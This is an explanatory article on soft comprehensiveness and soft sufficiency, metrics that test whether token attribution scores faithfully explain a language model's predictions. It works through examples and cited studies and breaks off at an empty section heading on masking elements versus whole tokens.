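# Soft comprehensiveness and soft sufficiency: graded tests of whether token attributions are faithful

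## What do comprehensiveness and sufficiency measure?

Soft comprehensiveness and soft sufficiency measure how accurately a set of scores, one for each word of a text, explains what a language model did with that text. Zhao and Aletras (2023) proposed them in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* to replace plain comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which measure how the prediction changes when words are deleted. The soft versions keep most of the original arithmetic, so this section explains the original measures first.

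Suppose a sentiment classifier reads a film review and outputs the probability that the review is positive. Given the text "a slow but wonderful film", the model first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (five here). It then looks up an embedding for each token, a list of several hundred numbers that represents the token in all later computation. Suppose the model outputs a probability of 0.90 for this review.

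An attribution method scores each input token by its importance to a prediction. For this review, it might give "wonderful" 0.8, "but" 0.3, "film" 0.2, "slow" 0.1 and "a" almost nothing. (All the numbers for this review are illustrative.) Some tools display the scores as a heat map over the text. Others present only the few highest-scoring tokens as the explanation, which researchers call the rationale. A one-token rationale for this review would be "wonderful".

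### Where the scores come from

Five attribution methods recur in the experiments on soft metrics:

- **Attention** takes the weights with which a transformer (the usual architecture of language models) mixes information from different tokens, and uses them directly as scores.
- **Input×gradient** multiplies each embedding by the gradient of the output, that is, by how fast the output moves when the embedding changes slightly.
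- **Integrated gradients** sums the gradients along a straight path from an all-zero embedding to the real one.
- **DeepLIFT** compares the activation of each neuron with its activation on a reference input, typically all-zero embeddings, and assigns the differences to the tokens.
- **Value zeroing** blanks the content that one token passes to the others, leaves the attention pattern as it was, and measures how far the model's internal representations move.

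*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues, 2023) introduced the last method, value zeroing. Inside a transformer, each token has a query and a key, which together determine the attention weights, and a value, which carries the content. Value zeroing sets only the value to zero. Zhao and Aletras used the first four methods on BERT and related classifiers. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) ran all five on the text generators Llama and Mistral, and note that value zeroing is slow because it needs many runs of the model.

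The same attribution method can give a token different scores depending on how its output is aggregated. Input×gradient produces one number for every dimension of every embedding, and these have to be combined into one number per token. Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, tried two ways of doing this and checked whether the scores for an English sentence agreed with the scores for its translations. The average correlation was 0.06 when they took the mean over dimensions and 0.72 when they took the square root of the sum of squares.

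### Faithful or merely convincing

Citing "wonderful" as the reason for a positive verdict is plausible, because most readers would accept it. The explanation is faithful only if the classifier relied on "wonderful". It may instead have relied on "but", having learned from its training data that reviews with "but" in the middle usually end well. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. In the paper's worst case, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and takes that explanation for the model's actual grounds.

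The two properties can come apart in practice. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, trained sentiment classifiers with an added penalty whenever attention in the top layer differed from the words that people had highlighted. On a 0–100 scale, the agreement of that attention with the human highlights rose from 35.6 to 78.6. For input×gradient, computed on the same classifiers, agreement went from 50.7 to 50.6. The attention had come to look human with little sign that the classifier relied more on the highlighted words. (This is not proof, since it judges one attribution method by others. But a real change in what the classifier used ought to have left a clearer trace in more than one of them.)

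### Deleting the rationale, or everything else

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are attempts to measure faithfulness without asking people what looks right. The standard definitions come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which annotators had marked the evidence for each answer. Write X for the full text, R for the rationale, and p(·) for the probability of the class that the model predicted on the full text. Then:

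comprehensiveness = p(X) − p(X without R)

sufficiency = p(X) − p(R alone)

In the example, deleting "wonderful" leaves "a slow but film". If the probability of "positive" falls from 0.90 to 0.62, comprehensiveness is 0.28. Keeping only "wonderful" might give a probability of 0.86, so sufficiency is 0.04. A good rationale has high comprehensiveness, because deleting it lowers the probability a lot, and *low* sufficiency, because keeping only the rationale lowers the probability very little.

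Either score can be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means that the model became more confident after the rationale was removed, which DeYoung and colleagues call counter-intuitive if the rationale really was the reason for the prediction. Negative sufficiency means that the model is more confident on the rationale alone than on the whole text. Both scores measure changes in confidence in the class the model predicted, so they need no correct labels and also apply to wrong predictions.

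Both measures are needed because a rationale can do well on one and badly on the other. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) describes a Wikipedia comment containing two personal insults, only one of which the annotator had highlighted. That insult alone was enough for the classifier to predict "attack", so the rationale was perfectly sufficient. Its comprehensiveness was only 0.001, because the other insult remained after the highlighted one was deleted and the prediction barely changed. The opposite can happen when tokens matter only in combination. If a prediction depends on two phrases and the rationale contains one of them, deleting that phrase changes the prediction, but keeping it alone is not enough to reproduce it.

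Offering the whole text as the rationale also scores well on both measures, because neither formula penalises length. Whoever runs the test therefore has to fix the rationale's length.

### Averaging over rationale lengths

DeYoung and colleagues first suggest setting the rationale's length to the average length of human rationales in the dataset. This requires human rationales and gives each dataset its own cut-off. They also propose an alternative, which later work mostly follows: compute the scores with the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens as the rationale, then average them. They call this average the "area over the perturbation curve" (AOPC).

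Their figures for movie reviews below all come from one classifier. LIME is an attribution method that fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on many altered copies of the text.

| Source of the scores | Agreement with human highlights (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
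| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random scores | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention agrees best with people. LIME agrees with them barely more than chance does, but it has the best result on both deletion scores. The bottom row is a baseline for these scores, because deleting tokens at random also lowers the model's confidence somewhat. Attention's score of 0.129 is therefore best judged against the random score of 0.058. Real methods do not always do better than random scores. On e-SNLI, where the model decides how two sentences relate logically, attention had a worse sufficiency (0.583) than random scores did (0.487).

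The same five percentages make for very different tests on texts of different lengths. In Zhao and Aletras's data, film-review sentences average 18 tokens, so 5% is less than one token and half is nine. Medical abstracts average 363 tokens, so 1% is three or four tokens and half is about 180. The tests also use only the tokens' ranking by score, so it makes no difference whether "wonderful" scored slightly or far above "but". Losing the size of that gap is one of the problems the soft versions are meant to fix.

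### Normalising by the zero baseline

Raw scores also depend on what the model outputs for an empty text. Carton and colleagues found that a classifier of Wikipedia comments predicted "no attack" in this case. Annotators had correctly highlighted nothing in the harmless comment "makes sense . have a good one ." This empty rationale was scored as 97% sufficient because "no attack" was the model's default.

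Their remedy is to measure every drop against the largest drop one would normally expect, the one from full text to no text:

D = max(0, p(X) − p(0))

Here p(0) is the probability of the same class on an input without information. Carton and colleagues used the empty text as this input. Zhao and Aletras set all the input embeddings to zero, and the model's output on that input is the zero baseline. The two inputs may give different probabilities, so the scores are not strictly interchangeable.

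Normalised comprehensiveness (NC) is the drop from deleting the rationale, with negative values set to 0, as a share of D:

NC = max(0, p(X) − p(X without R)) / D

For normalised sufficiency (NS), both papers first turn the scale round. They define S(R) = 1 − max(0, p(X) − p(R alone)), so that a better rationale gets a higher number, and rescale it so that an input without information gets 0:

NS = (S(R) − S(0)) / (1 − S(0))

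Since S(0) is just 1 − D, this simplifies to NS = 1 − max(0, p(X) − p(R alone)) / D. Suppose the classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.50 on the zeroed input. D is then 0.40, and the example comes out like this:

| Measure | Value for the rationale "wonderful" | Better when |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.28 | higher |
| Sufficiency | 0.04 | **lower** |
| NC | 0.28 / 0.40 = 0.70 | higher |
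| NS | 1 − 0.04 / 0.40 = 0.90 | higher |

Papers use "sufficiency" for scores that run in opposite directions. Zaman and Belinkov report the original form, where lower is better. Carton and colleagues use the same word for the reversed form, where higher is better, as do Zhao and Aletras. A sufficiency of 0.9 is therefore good in one paper and bad in another. From here on, NC and NS mean the normalised forms of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and higher is better for both.

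Normalisation changed some conclusions. After Carton and colleagues applied it, the rationales for harmless comments were barely more informative than an empty rationale. In a fact-checking dataset, evidence that refuted a claim had seemed much more comprehensive than evidence that supported one. Normalisation closed this gap, which suggests that the gap came from the model's bias towards one answer, but a similar gap in movie reviews remained.

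Dividing by D makes NC sensitive to small changes in probability when D is small. If the model gives 0.90 on the full text and 0.88 on the zeroed one, a drop of one percentage point moves NC by half its range. If D is 0, the ratio is undefined. The drop can also exceed D. "A slow but film" could well read as negative, and if the probability of "positive" fell to 0.30, the drop of 0.60 would be one and a half times D. Carton and colleagues cap such values at 1, but the formulas of Zhao and Aletras do not.

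### No ground truth to check against

Nobody knows the true reasons for an ordinary neural network's predictions, so we can't validate a faithfulness metric by checking whether it rewards the right explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot supply these reasons, because if they understood the model well enough to judge an explanation of it, they would not need the explanation. Human highlights record what *should* have decided the prediction, so a metric tuned to match them would measure plausibility again.

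Human highlights score unevenly on the deletion metrics. With RoBERTa, the most accurate classifier that Carton and colleagues tested, their raw comprehensiveness was only between about 0.3 and 0.5 across six datasets. The cause of a low score is hard to identify. Sometimes the annotator missed something, like the second insult. In other cases the model had not learned the task. For example, one text had a man who "sits on a couch" and a claim that he was "laying down". The annotator's highlights were enough for a person to see the contradiction, but their sufficiency was 0.002 on the reversed scale. The metric may also be at fault, because deletion can disturb a model in ways unrelated to the importance of the missing words. Heat-maps also rest on the assumption that different parts of a text contribute independently, which Jacovi and Goldberg spell out without endorsing.

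DeYoung and colleagues accordingly presented their two scores as a starting point and called the measurement of faithfulness an open question. Such metrics can only be checked indirectly, most commonly by comparison with random scores like those in their tables. Nobody knows the right attribution for "a slow but wonderful film", but a random one is very unlikely to be right, so a metric that regularly rates random attributions above a real method's has a problem.

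## Why is deleting whole tokens an unreliable test?

NC and NS tend to rise as the rationale gets longer, and they ignore how far apart the attribution scores are. They also rely on the model's output for text with tokens deleted, which is unlike the text it learned from. Deleting almost any tokens hurts a prediction, so a large drop is weak evidence that the deleted tokens were the ones that mattered most to the model.

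### Longer rationales score higher

Zhao and Aletras scored five attribution methods and a random baseline on four datasets, separately at each rationale length. Normalized comprehensiveness (NC) and normalized sufficiency (NS) generally rose with length, for the random baseline as well as the real methods. This is roughly what one would expect even when attribution scores are poor, because a longer rationale contains more of the full text. Keeping only the rationale therefore preserves more of the prediction, and deleting it leaves less text to support the prediction.

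On the two datasets with short texts (film-review sentences and news articles), the NC and NS curves lay close together or overlapped. On the two datasets with longer texts, NC and NS behaved differently. For medical abstracts, NC responded less to length. Zhao and Aletras suspect that the first few deletions had already removed everything relevant. In a 300-token abstract, 2% is six tokens, and those may be the only ones relevant to the question.

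They also measured diagnosticity, the share of cases in which a metric rates a real attribution above a random one. For NC and NS, it generally fell as rationales got longer, although on film reviews and news articles it rose at first. They attribute this to long random rationales containing enough information to be hard to outscore. Suppose the classifier relies only on "wonderful" in "a slow but wonderful film". A random one-token rationale includes that word one time in five, and a random three-token rationale three times in five.

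A rationale length that gives explanations higher scores can be a worse length for judging them. Zhao and Aletras show this with MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset with passages of about 305 tokens. NC and NS were higher with 30% of tokens in the rationale than with 20%, but they were worse at separating real attributions from random ones. The usual average over five lengths avoids relying on a single length, but the result still depends on which lengths are included, and at 50% a random rationale contains half of the text.

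### Text with gaps is unlike the training data

A classifier learns from whole texts. Few reviewers would write "a slow but film", so this input is out-of-distribution, meaning that it differs from the training data, and the output may be a poor guide to the model's normal behaviour. When the probability of "positive" falls after this deletion, some of the drop may come from the missing praise and some from the broken sentence. NC counts the whole drop as evidence for the rationale. NS can involve even stranger inputs, since a short rationale on its own is just a few disconnected tokens.

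How a network behaves on inputs that training never covered can depend on accidents, such as its random starting weights. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024) give a simple demonstration with RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*. They replaced every token of the test texts with a mask symbol, leaving only the text's length as a clue. A classifier that coped with this would do at least as well as always guessing the most common class, but RoBERTa did worse after ordinary fine-tuning (the extra training that turns a general language model into a classifier).

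They also ran a statistical test on partly masked texts, comparing the model's internal representations with those it produced on validation data. Masked inputs consistently passed as in-distribution only if the model had been fine-tuned with heavy masking. BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions, was a partial exception. Madsen and colleagues suspect that, because BoolQ's training set is small, the model retained some of what it had learned about the mask symbol in its original training. Their experiments used masking, which leaves a placeholder where the word was, so they don't directly measure the effect of deletion. But RoBERTa's original training included some masked words, so there is little reason to expect it to cope better with missing ones.

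Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, compared five ways of hiding a token:

- deleting it, which also shifts the position of every later token;
- blocking attention to it, which leaves the other positions unchanged;
- replacing it with the mask symbol;
- setting its embedding to zero;
- letting a second language model fill the gap with likely words, then averaging the predictions over several fillings.

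They compared the methods by hiding randomly chosen tokens and checking how robust the predictions were. For most methods, they took a majority vote over ten differently masked copies of each text. The filling method was more than ten times slower than the others, so they used only one copy per text for it. They chose to block attention in their later searches for good rationales.

They also trained a second set of classifiers on both full texts and texts with some tokens hidden. On film reviews, these classifiers were almost as accurate as ordinary ones (92.4% against 92.9%), but the deletion scores changed much more. The table gives results for the 500 shortest reviews in the test set, on a 0–100 scale, with sufficiency in its original direction. Anchors is an attribution method that looks for a small set of words sufficient to fix the prediction. Exhaustive search tries every rationale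 of the allowed length.

| Source of the rationale | Sufficiency, ordinary classifier (lower is better) | Sufficiency, trained with gaps | Comprehensiveness, ordinary classifier (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness, trained with gaps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIME | 1.98 | 5.92 | 52.42 | 45.75 |
| Anchors | 3.44 | 17.69 | 30.03 | 24.19 |
| Exhaustive search | −0.91 | 2.68 | 56.29 | 49.26 |

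All three sources look better on the ordinary classifier, on both measures. The differences between methods also change. On sufficiency, Anchors is 1.5 points behind LIME on the ordinary classifier and 11.8 points behind on the one trained with gaps. Some of these changes may be real, because the classifiers are different models and each got its own explanations. But they do the task about equally well, and I'd expect much smaller changes if the scores reflected only what the models rely on in normal text.

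Training the model on texts with gaps is one remedy, and Madsen and colleagues found that a version of it did not reduce accuracy on full texts. But it only works for people who can train the model, and the scores then describe the new model, which may differ from the one already in use. Text generators have the same problem. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) argues that removing tokens gives these models out-of-distribution inputs because they learned by predicting the next token of ordinary text.

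### The size of the scores doesn't count

In the film-review example, the attribution method scored "wonderful" far above the next token, "but" (0.8 against 0.3). Suppose a second method ranks the five tokens in the same order but scores them 0.34, 0.33, 0.32, 0.31 and 0.30. The first method implies that one word dominated the prediction, while the second implies that all five mattered about equally. Yet the methods get identical NC and NS at every rationale length, because their top one, two, three and four tokens are the same.

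Zhao and Aletras illustrate the fault with a slightly different case. In their figure, two invented methods pick the same top two tokens, "like" and "movie", but score and rank them differently. Zhao and Aletras conclude that deletion tests would rate both methods as equally faithful. This is right for a two-token rationale, where both methods delete the same tokens, but not for a one-token rationale, where one would delete "like" and the other "movie", and the predictions could well differ. The usual average over several lengths can include a one-token rationale, since the top 10% of a ten-token sentence is a single token. The example therefore shows a tie at one length, whereas methods with identical rankings tie at every length.

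Deleting whole tokens is unreliable when many tokens have nearly equal scores. Integrated gradients gave such scores on a news article about the American Olympic softball team. Zhao and Aletras took the top 20% of tokens as the rationale and got an NC of 0.186 and an NS of 0.016, compared with 0.194 and 0.020 for a random rationale. Integrated gradients may have failed on this article, or the classifier may have used many words about equally, in which case the even scores were correct and an accurate explanation got a poor result. NC and NS can't distinguish these possibilities, because with a 20% cut-off a tiny difference in score can decide whether a token is kept or deleted.

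Ignoring the sizes of the scores has an advantage, because attribution methods don't share a scale. Attention weights over a text add up to 1, while gradient-based scores can be of almost any size. Multiplying all of a method's scores by ten doesn't change the result of a deletion test. Any test that uses the sizes has to handle differences in scale some other way.

### Deleting anything does damage

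Deleting a fifth of a text often makes the model less confident, whichever fifth is deleted. Zhao and Aletras show this with a medical abstract about aliskiren, a drug for high blood pressure. Deleting the 20% of tokens that DeepLIFT ranked highest gave a high NC of 0.813, but deleting a random 20% gave 0.853. DeepLIFT's selection included the drug's name but also many repeated tokens, among them "from" and "in". The random selection was more varied, and deleting it may have removed more information for that reason.

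*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) builds its test around this kind of comparison. It first measures how much of the prediction is preserved when only the rationale is kept. In the paper's worked example, a classifier gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a 0.78 probability of being positive and an empty text 0.50. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" left, the probability is 0.72, so the rationale preserves (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 0.79 of the signal. This score is essentially NS, except that it can exceed 1 and uses an empty text as its baseline.

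The next step is to draw 50 random sets of tokens, each as large as the rationale, and compute the same quantity for each. The win rate is the share of random sets that the rationale beats. If it beats 46 of the 50, the win rate is 92%, whereas an uninformative attribution would average about 50%. Even a win rate of 92% on one text is weak evidence, because the paper's formula gives a p-value of (4 + 1) / (50 + 1), or about 0.10. The reported win rates therefore come from up to 500 texts per dataset.

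Basu and Chakraborty applied this to 56 combinations of seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, four English datasets, and two attribution methods, attention and gradients. With deletion, the win rate was below 50% in 18 combinations, 14 of which involved gradients. Some were so close to 50% (49.4% and 49.6%) that "no better than random" is a fairer description than the paper's label, "anti-faithful". Others were far below 50%, such as GPT-2's gradients on e-SNLI, the sentence-pair task, which had a win rate of 29.5%. On some film reviews, Llama 3.1's gradients gave the highest score to the opening "a" and missed the adjectives that carried the sentiment.

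Basu and Chakraborty compared their approach directly with ERASER, the benchmark of DeYoung and colleagues, on reasoning steps instead of tokens. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, so one can delete some of these sentences, ask for a new answer and see whether it changes. The comparison covered 120 configurations, from ten models, six tasks and two metrics. They counted an ERASER score above 0.5 as a positive verdict, and also a win rate above 55%, where the win rate is how often the deletion had a larger effect than a random one. They report that the two approaches disagreed on comprehensiveness in 44% of cases, and that ERASER gave the positive verdict in 49 of the 53 disagreements (92%). For one Llama model with 70 billion parameters, on film reviews, raw comprehensiveness was 0.86 but the win rate was only 20%, which means that the deletions had a large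 effect but random deletions usually had an effect at least as large.

I would treat the 44% and the 92% with some caution:

- Fifty-three disagreements are 44% of all 120 configurations, so the figure seems to cover both metrics, although the text gives it for comprehensiveness alone.
- The cut-offs are Basu and Chakraborty's own. With a pass mark of 0.9 in place of 0.5, the Llama example would fail both tests and no longer count as a disagreement.
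- DeYoung and colleagues printed results for random scores next to those of real methods, so a careful reader of their tables could already make a similar comparison.
- Removing a whole sentence of reasoning is a different operation from removing a token.

A raw score reported by itself is still unreliable. An explanation can have a comprehensiveness of 0.86 and be worse than random, and the same thing happens with tokens in the aliskiren abstract.

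### Three senses of "unstable"

Researchers who call deletion scores unstable can mean three different things.

One reason is that the result depends on the length of the rationale. Basu and Chakraborty compared attention and gradients for GPT-2 on German sentiment data. With the top 10% of tokens as the rationale, gradients did better, with a win rate of 54.5% against 47.2%. With the top 50%, attention did better, with 66.6% against 42.0%. They compared each rationale with random token sets of the same size, so matching for size doesn't by itself remove the dependence on length.

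Another reason is that the result depends on what kind of unnatural input the test creates. For GPT-2's attention on the same film reviews, Basu and Chakraborty found a win rate of 59.8% when they deleted the tokens outside the rationale, but 12.9% when they replaced those tokens with a symbol for unknown words. They attribute the drop to GPT-2 producing degenerate outputs on masked text.

Basu and Chakraborty also tried a milder method, which replaces the removed tokens with tokens from other texts in the dataset, excluding words that would give away the answer. This preserves the length of the text, but the result is not natural English (their example is "gorgeous a seductive an"). On e-SNLI, the win rate of Llama 3.2's attention fell from 86.4% with deletion to 42.6% with replacement, while Qwen 2.5's barely changed, from 77.3% to 77.5%. Switching methods moved five of the 28 combinations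 of model and dataset across the 55% threshold that Basu and Chakraborty use for positive evidence. The other 23 stayed on the same side, but one would not know in advance which ones would.

The test is also unreliable because its ranking of attribution methods changes with the model, dataset, metric or prompt. Manna and Sett (2024), in *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, tested six methods on BERT and on DistilBERT, a smaller version of it. On news articles, the comprehensiveness of gradient×input was 0.04 for DistilBERT and 0.46 for BERT. Integrated gradients multiplied by the input scored higher than plain gradients on DistilBERT (0.54 against 0.44) but lower on BERT (0.47 against 0.51).

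The top of the ranking was steadier, with LIME and a related method, SHAP, getting the two highest comprehensiveness scores on both models and all three datasets. They may be the most faithful methods, or they may score well partly because they work like the test, by removing words and seeing how the output changes.

Rewording a prompt can also reverse a ranking. Basu and Chakraborty asked GPT-2 to classify film reviews with several prompts. Attention had a higher win rate than gradients with the standard prompt (72.7% against 62.0%) but a lower one with a shorter prompt (43.4% against 55.2%). However, GPT-2 classified only 52% of the reviews correctly with the standard prompt and 59% with the shorter one. Guessing would get about half right, so there may not have been much of a decision to explain.

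A ranking of attribution methods can change between models or tasks even when the metric is sound. BERT and DistilBERT are different networks, and gradient×input may describe one better than the other. Madsen and colleagues cite two earlier studies that concluded that faithfulness depends on both the model and the task. A result that changes with the rationale's length or the way tokens are removed is stronger evidence against the metric, because the model and its attribution scores are the same and only the test has changed.

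## How do the soft versions mask the input?

Zhao and Aletras removed the cut-off between the rationale and the rest of the text. In their soft versions, Soft-NC and Soft-NS, any token can lose part of its embedding, and its attribution score determines how much. They call this soft erasure, as opposed to the hard erasure of whole tokens. The other steps are the same as in NC and NS.

### The procedure

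The calculation for one text and one attribution method goes as follows:

1. Convert the method's scores to numbers between 0 and 1. Call a token's converted score a.
2. For Soft-NS, draw a 1 or a 0 for every element of the token's embedding (every number in the list), with probability a of drawing a 1. Keep the elements that drew a 1 and set the others to zero.
3. Do this for all tokens, run the model on the masked embeddings and note the probability of the predicted class.
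4. For Soft-NC, repeat steps 2 and 3 with probability 1 − a in place of a, so that important tokens lose the most.
5. Put the two probabilities into the formulas below.

Suppose an embedding had only four elements, (0.4, −1.2, 0.7, 0.1), and the token's score was 0.75. The draw might be (1, 1, 0, 1), which leaves (0.4, −1.2, 0, 0.1). Another draw might zero a different element, or two, or none, but on average three of the four are kept.

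Real embeddings are much longer. The standard version of BERT uses 768 elements per token, so the scores from the earlier film review would lead to roughly these numbers:

| Token | Score | Elements kept for Soft-NS | Elements kept for Soft-NC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| wonderful | 0.8 | 614 | 154 |
| but | 0.3 | 230 | 538 |
| film | 0.2 | 154 | 614 |
| slow | 0.1 | 77 | 691 |
| a | 0.0 | 0 | 768 |

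For Soft-NS, the model receives most of the embedding of "wonderful" and small parts of the other words' embeddings. For Soft-NC, it receives the review with most of the embedding of "wonderful" removed. If the attribution is faithful, the prediction should change little under Soft-NS and weaken under Soft-NC. Neither method changes any token's position, as deletion would.

Write K for the input whose elements survive with probability a, and L for the input whose elements survive with probability 1 − a. With X, p(·) and D as before:

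Soft-NS = 1 − max(0, p(X) − p(K)) / D

Soft-NC = max(0, p(X) − p(L)) / D

These are the formulas for NS and NC with a masked text in place of a shortened one. As with the hard versions, higher scores are better for both, and scores can fall outside the range from 0 to 1.

Soft-NC and Soft-NS use masks with opposite probabilities, so they come from separate runs of the model and can disagree. If both used the same masked input, one would always determine the other and there would be no point in reporting two. The published notation can mislead here, because Zhao and Aletras write X′ for both K and L. *Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025), which proposes an attribution method based on adding noise to embeddings, even defines the unnormalised soft sufficiency as 1 minus the unnormalised soft comprehensiveness.

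Hard erasure is nearly a special case of this procedure. If an attribution method gave 1 to the tokens in the rationale and 0 to all others, Soft-NS would keep the rationale whole and replace the other tokens with zeros. The only difference would be that NS removes those tokens entirely.

The formulas above are for classifiers. For text generators, *ReAGent* (Zhao and Shan, 2024) keeps the masking but replaces the drop in one probability with a distance between two distributions over the whole vocabulary.

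### A four-word example

Consider the sentence "I like this movie" and an imaginary sentiment classifier that responds to the masks in the simplest possible way. Write r for the fraction of a token's elements that the mask keeps, and let the probability of "positive" be

p = 0.5 + 0.35 · r(like) + 0.10 · r(movie)

The full sentence gets 0.95 and the all-zero input gets 0.50, so D is 0.45. The classifier ignores "I" and "this". It relies on the remaining two words, but three and a half times as much on "like" as on the other.

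Method A scores "like" 0.8 and "movie" 0.2. Method B wrongly reverses these scores. A third method, A′, has the right order but a smaller gap, with 0.6 and 0.4. All three give the other tokens 0.

For method A's Soft-NS, the mask keeps about 80% of "like" and 20% of "movie". The probability is then 0.5 + 0.28 + 0.02 = 0.80, a drop of 0.15, and Soft-NS is 1 − 0.15/0.45 = 0.667. For Soft-NC, it keeps 20% of "like" and 80% of "movie". The probability is 0.5 + 0.07 + 0.08 = 0.65, a drop of 0.30, and Soft-NC is 0.30/0.45 = 0.667. The same steps for the other two methods give the last column of this table:

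| Method | Score of "like" | Score of "movie" | NC and NS, one-token rationale | NC and NS, two-token rationale | Expected Soft-NC and Soft-NS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.778 | 1 | 0.667 |
| A′ | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.778 | 1 | 0.556 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.222 | 1 | 0.333 |

With a two-token rationale, all three methods get perfect hard scores, even B, which ranks the two words in the wrong order. B scores worse with a one-token rationale, but A and A′ have the same hard scores at every length, while the soft scores distinguish all three methods.

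Soft-NC and Soft-NS are equal here only because this classifier adds up the contributions of its words, so both are averages of the attribution scores, weighted by the classifier's weights (0.35 and 0.10). Redundant words, or words that matter only in combination, would make the two measures differ, as they do with hard erasure.

The weighted average also means that soft erasure doesn't necessarily reward scores of the correct size, even though it takes their size into account. The classifier gets 78% of its evidence from "like" and 22% from "movie", but an attribution with exactly those scores gets 0.654, slightly less than A. An attribution that gives "like" 1 and "movie" 0 gets 0.778, although it wrongly implies that "movie" played no part. For a fixed total, the attribution with the highest soft score in this model is the one that puts everything on the most important token.

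### Bringing the scores into range

The first step of the procedure, converting attribution scores to probabilities, can change the result. It is needed because many attribution scores fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Gradient-based scores, for example, can be negative, which usually means that a token counted against the prediction. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues score a token by how far the output probability falls when they add noise to its embedding, so the score is negative when the noise raises that probability. Other methods need no conversion. ReAGent, which Zhao and Shan proposed, ends with a softmax, a function that makes all scores positive and makes them add up to 1.

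Zhao and Aletras give no conversion rule in their paper. They say only that the attention scores are normalised and leave the rest to the accompanying code, SoftFaith. In describing the metrics, Huang and Chan assume that the scores already lie between 0 and 1.

Two reasonable rules for scaling the scores can rank the same attributions differently. Suppose the raw scores for "like" and "movie" are 8 and 2 from method A, 6 and 4 from A′, and 2 and 8 from B. Dividing each method's scores by their sum gives the scores used above. Dividing them by the method's highest score gives 1 and 0.25 for A, 1 and 0.67 for A′, and 0.25 and 1 for B.

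| Method | Soft scores after dividing by the sum | Soft scores after dividing by the highest score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.667 | 0.833 |
| A′ | 0.556 | 0.926 |
| B | 0.333 | 0.417 |

Switching rules reverses the ranking of A and A′, even though the classifier and raw attributions stay the same. Dividing by the highest score gives A′ a larger total than A, and larger scores can help by themselves. A later section examines this effect.

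Negative scores require another decision. Say a gradient-based method gives "wonderful" 0.8, "a" 0 and "slow" −0.4. Rescaling the scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1 gives "wonderful" 1, "a" 0.33 and "slow" 0. Soft-NS then keeps a third of a meaningless word and erases one that influenced the prediction. Ignoring the signs and dividing by the largest value instead gives "wonderful" 1, "slow" 0.5 and "a" 0. This treats "slow" as important even though it pushed the prediction towards the other class. Both choices are defensible, but they test different claims about what the model did.

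Scores already in the range can still be awkwardly small. Attention weights add up to 1, so they average less than 0.003 in a medical abstract of 363 tokens. With these weights unchanged, Soft-NS would keep about two of the 768 elements of an average token.

### Dropout without the rescaling

Zhao and Aletras describe their masking as a special case of dropout, applied to embeddings. Dropout is a standard training technique that sets a random selection of a neural network's internal values to zero at each step, so that the network learns not to depend on any single one. Soft erasure also sets values to zero at random, but it uses a different rate for each token instead of dropout's usual single rate for a whole layer. It is applied after training, when dropout is normally switched off, to test whether token attributions are faithful.

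Zhao and Aletras's formula also differs from dropout in that it leaves the surviving elements unchanged. Dropout usually divides them by the probability of keeping them, to compensate for the missing values. At a keeping probability of 0.8, the surviving elements grow by a quarter, and the average over many draws equals the original embedding. Without this step, the average masked embedding is a times the original, so the embedding of a token with a low score shrinks on average as well as becoming noisy.

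The metric works in the four-word example because of the fading. With rescaling, "like" and "movie" would both keep their full strength on average, whatever their scores, unless a score was exactly 0 or 1. Methods A and B would then each get a Soft-NS close to 1 and a Soft-NC close to 0, and only the amount of noise would still depend on the attribution. Common dropout functions rescale, so anyone who reimplements the metric with a ready-made one should check whether it does.

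Multiplying each embedding by a would fade it without any randomness, an option Zhao and Aletras don't discuss. This may fade tokens less than intended in models such as Llama, which rescale every token's vector to a standard size before the first attention layer. Rescaling would largely undo a uniform shrinking, but it can't restore elements that a random mask has set to zero.

### How many masks to draw

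Because the masks are random, a second run on the same text gives a slightly different score. Zhao and Aletras don't say in the paper how many masks they drew per text. Huang and Chan averaged over 15 masks for their own variants of the metrics.

In the four-word example, a single mask would nearly be enough. Each token has 768 elements, so the fraction kept is always close to the score, and method A's Soft-NS varies around 0.667 with a standard deviation of about 0.012. But the example treats all elements of an embedding as interchangeable, whereas a trained network may depend on some much more than on others. Two masks that keep the same fraction of "like" could then have quite different effects.

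If there are several masks, the order of the calculation also matters, because both formulas set negative drops to zero. Suppose the full text gets a probability of 0.90, D is 0.40, and two masks for Soft-NC give 0.93 and 0.87. Averaging the probabilities first gives 0.90, so there is no drop and Soft-NC is 0. Applying the formula to each mask first gives 0 and 0.075, which average about 0.04. Averaging last therefore makes random variation look like comprehensiveness. The effect is small here, but it grows with the noise and matters most for attributions whose true drop is close to zero.

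### Masking elements or masking whole tokens

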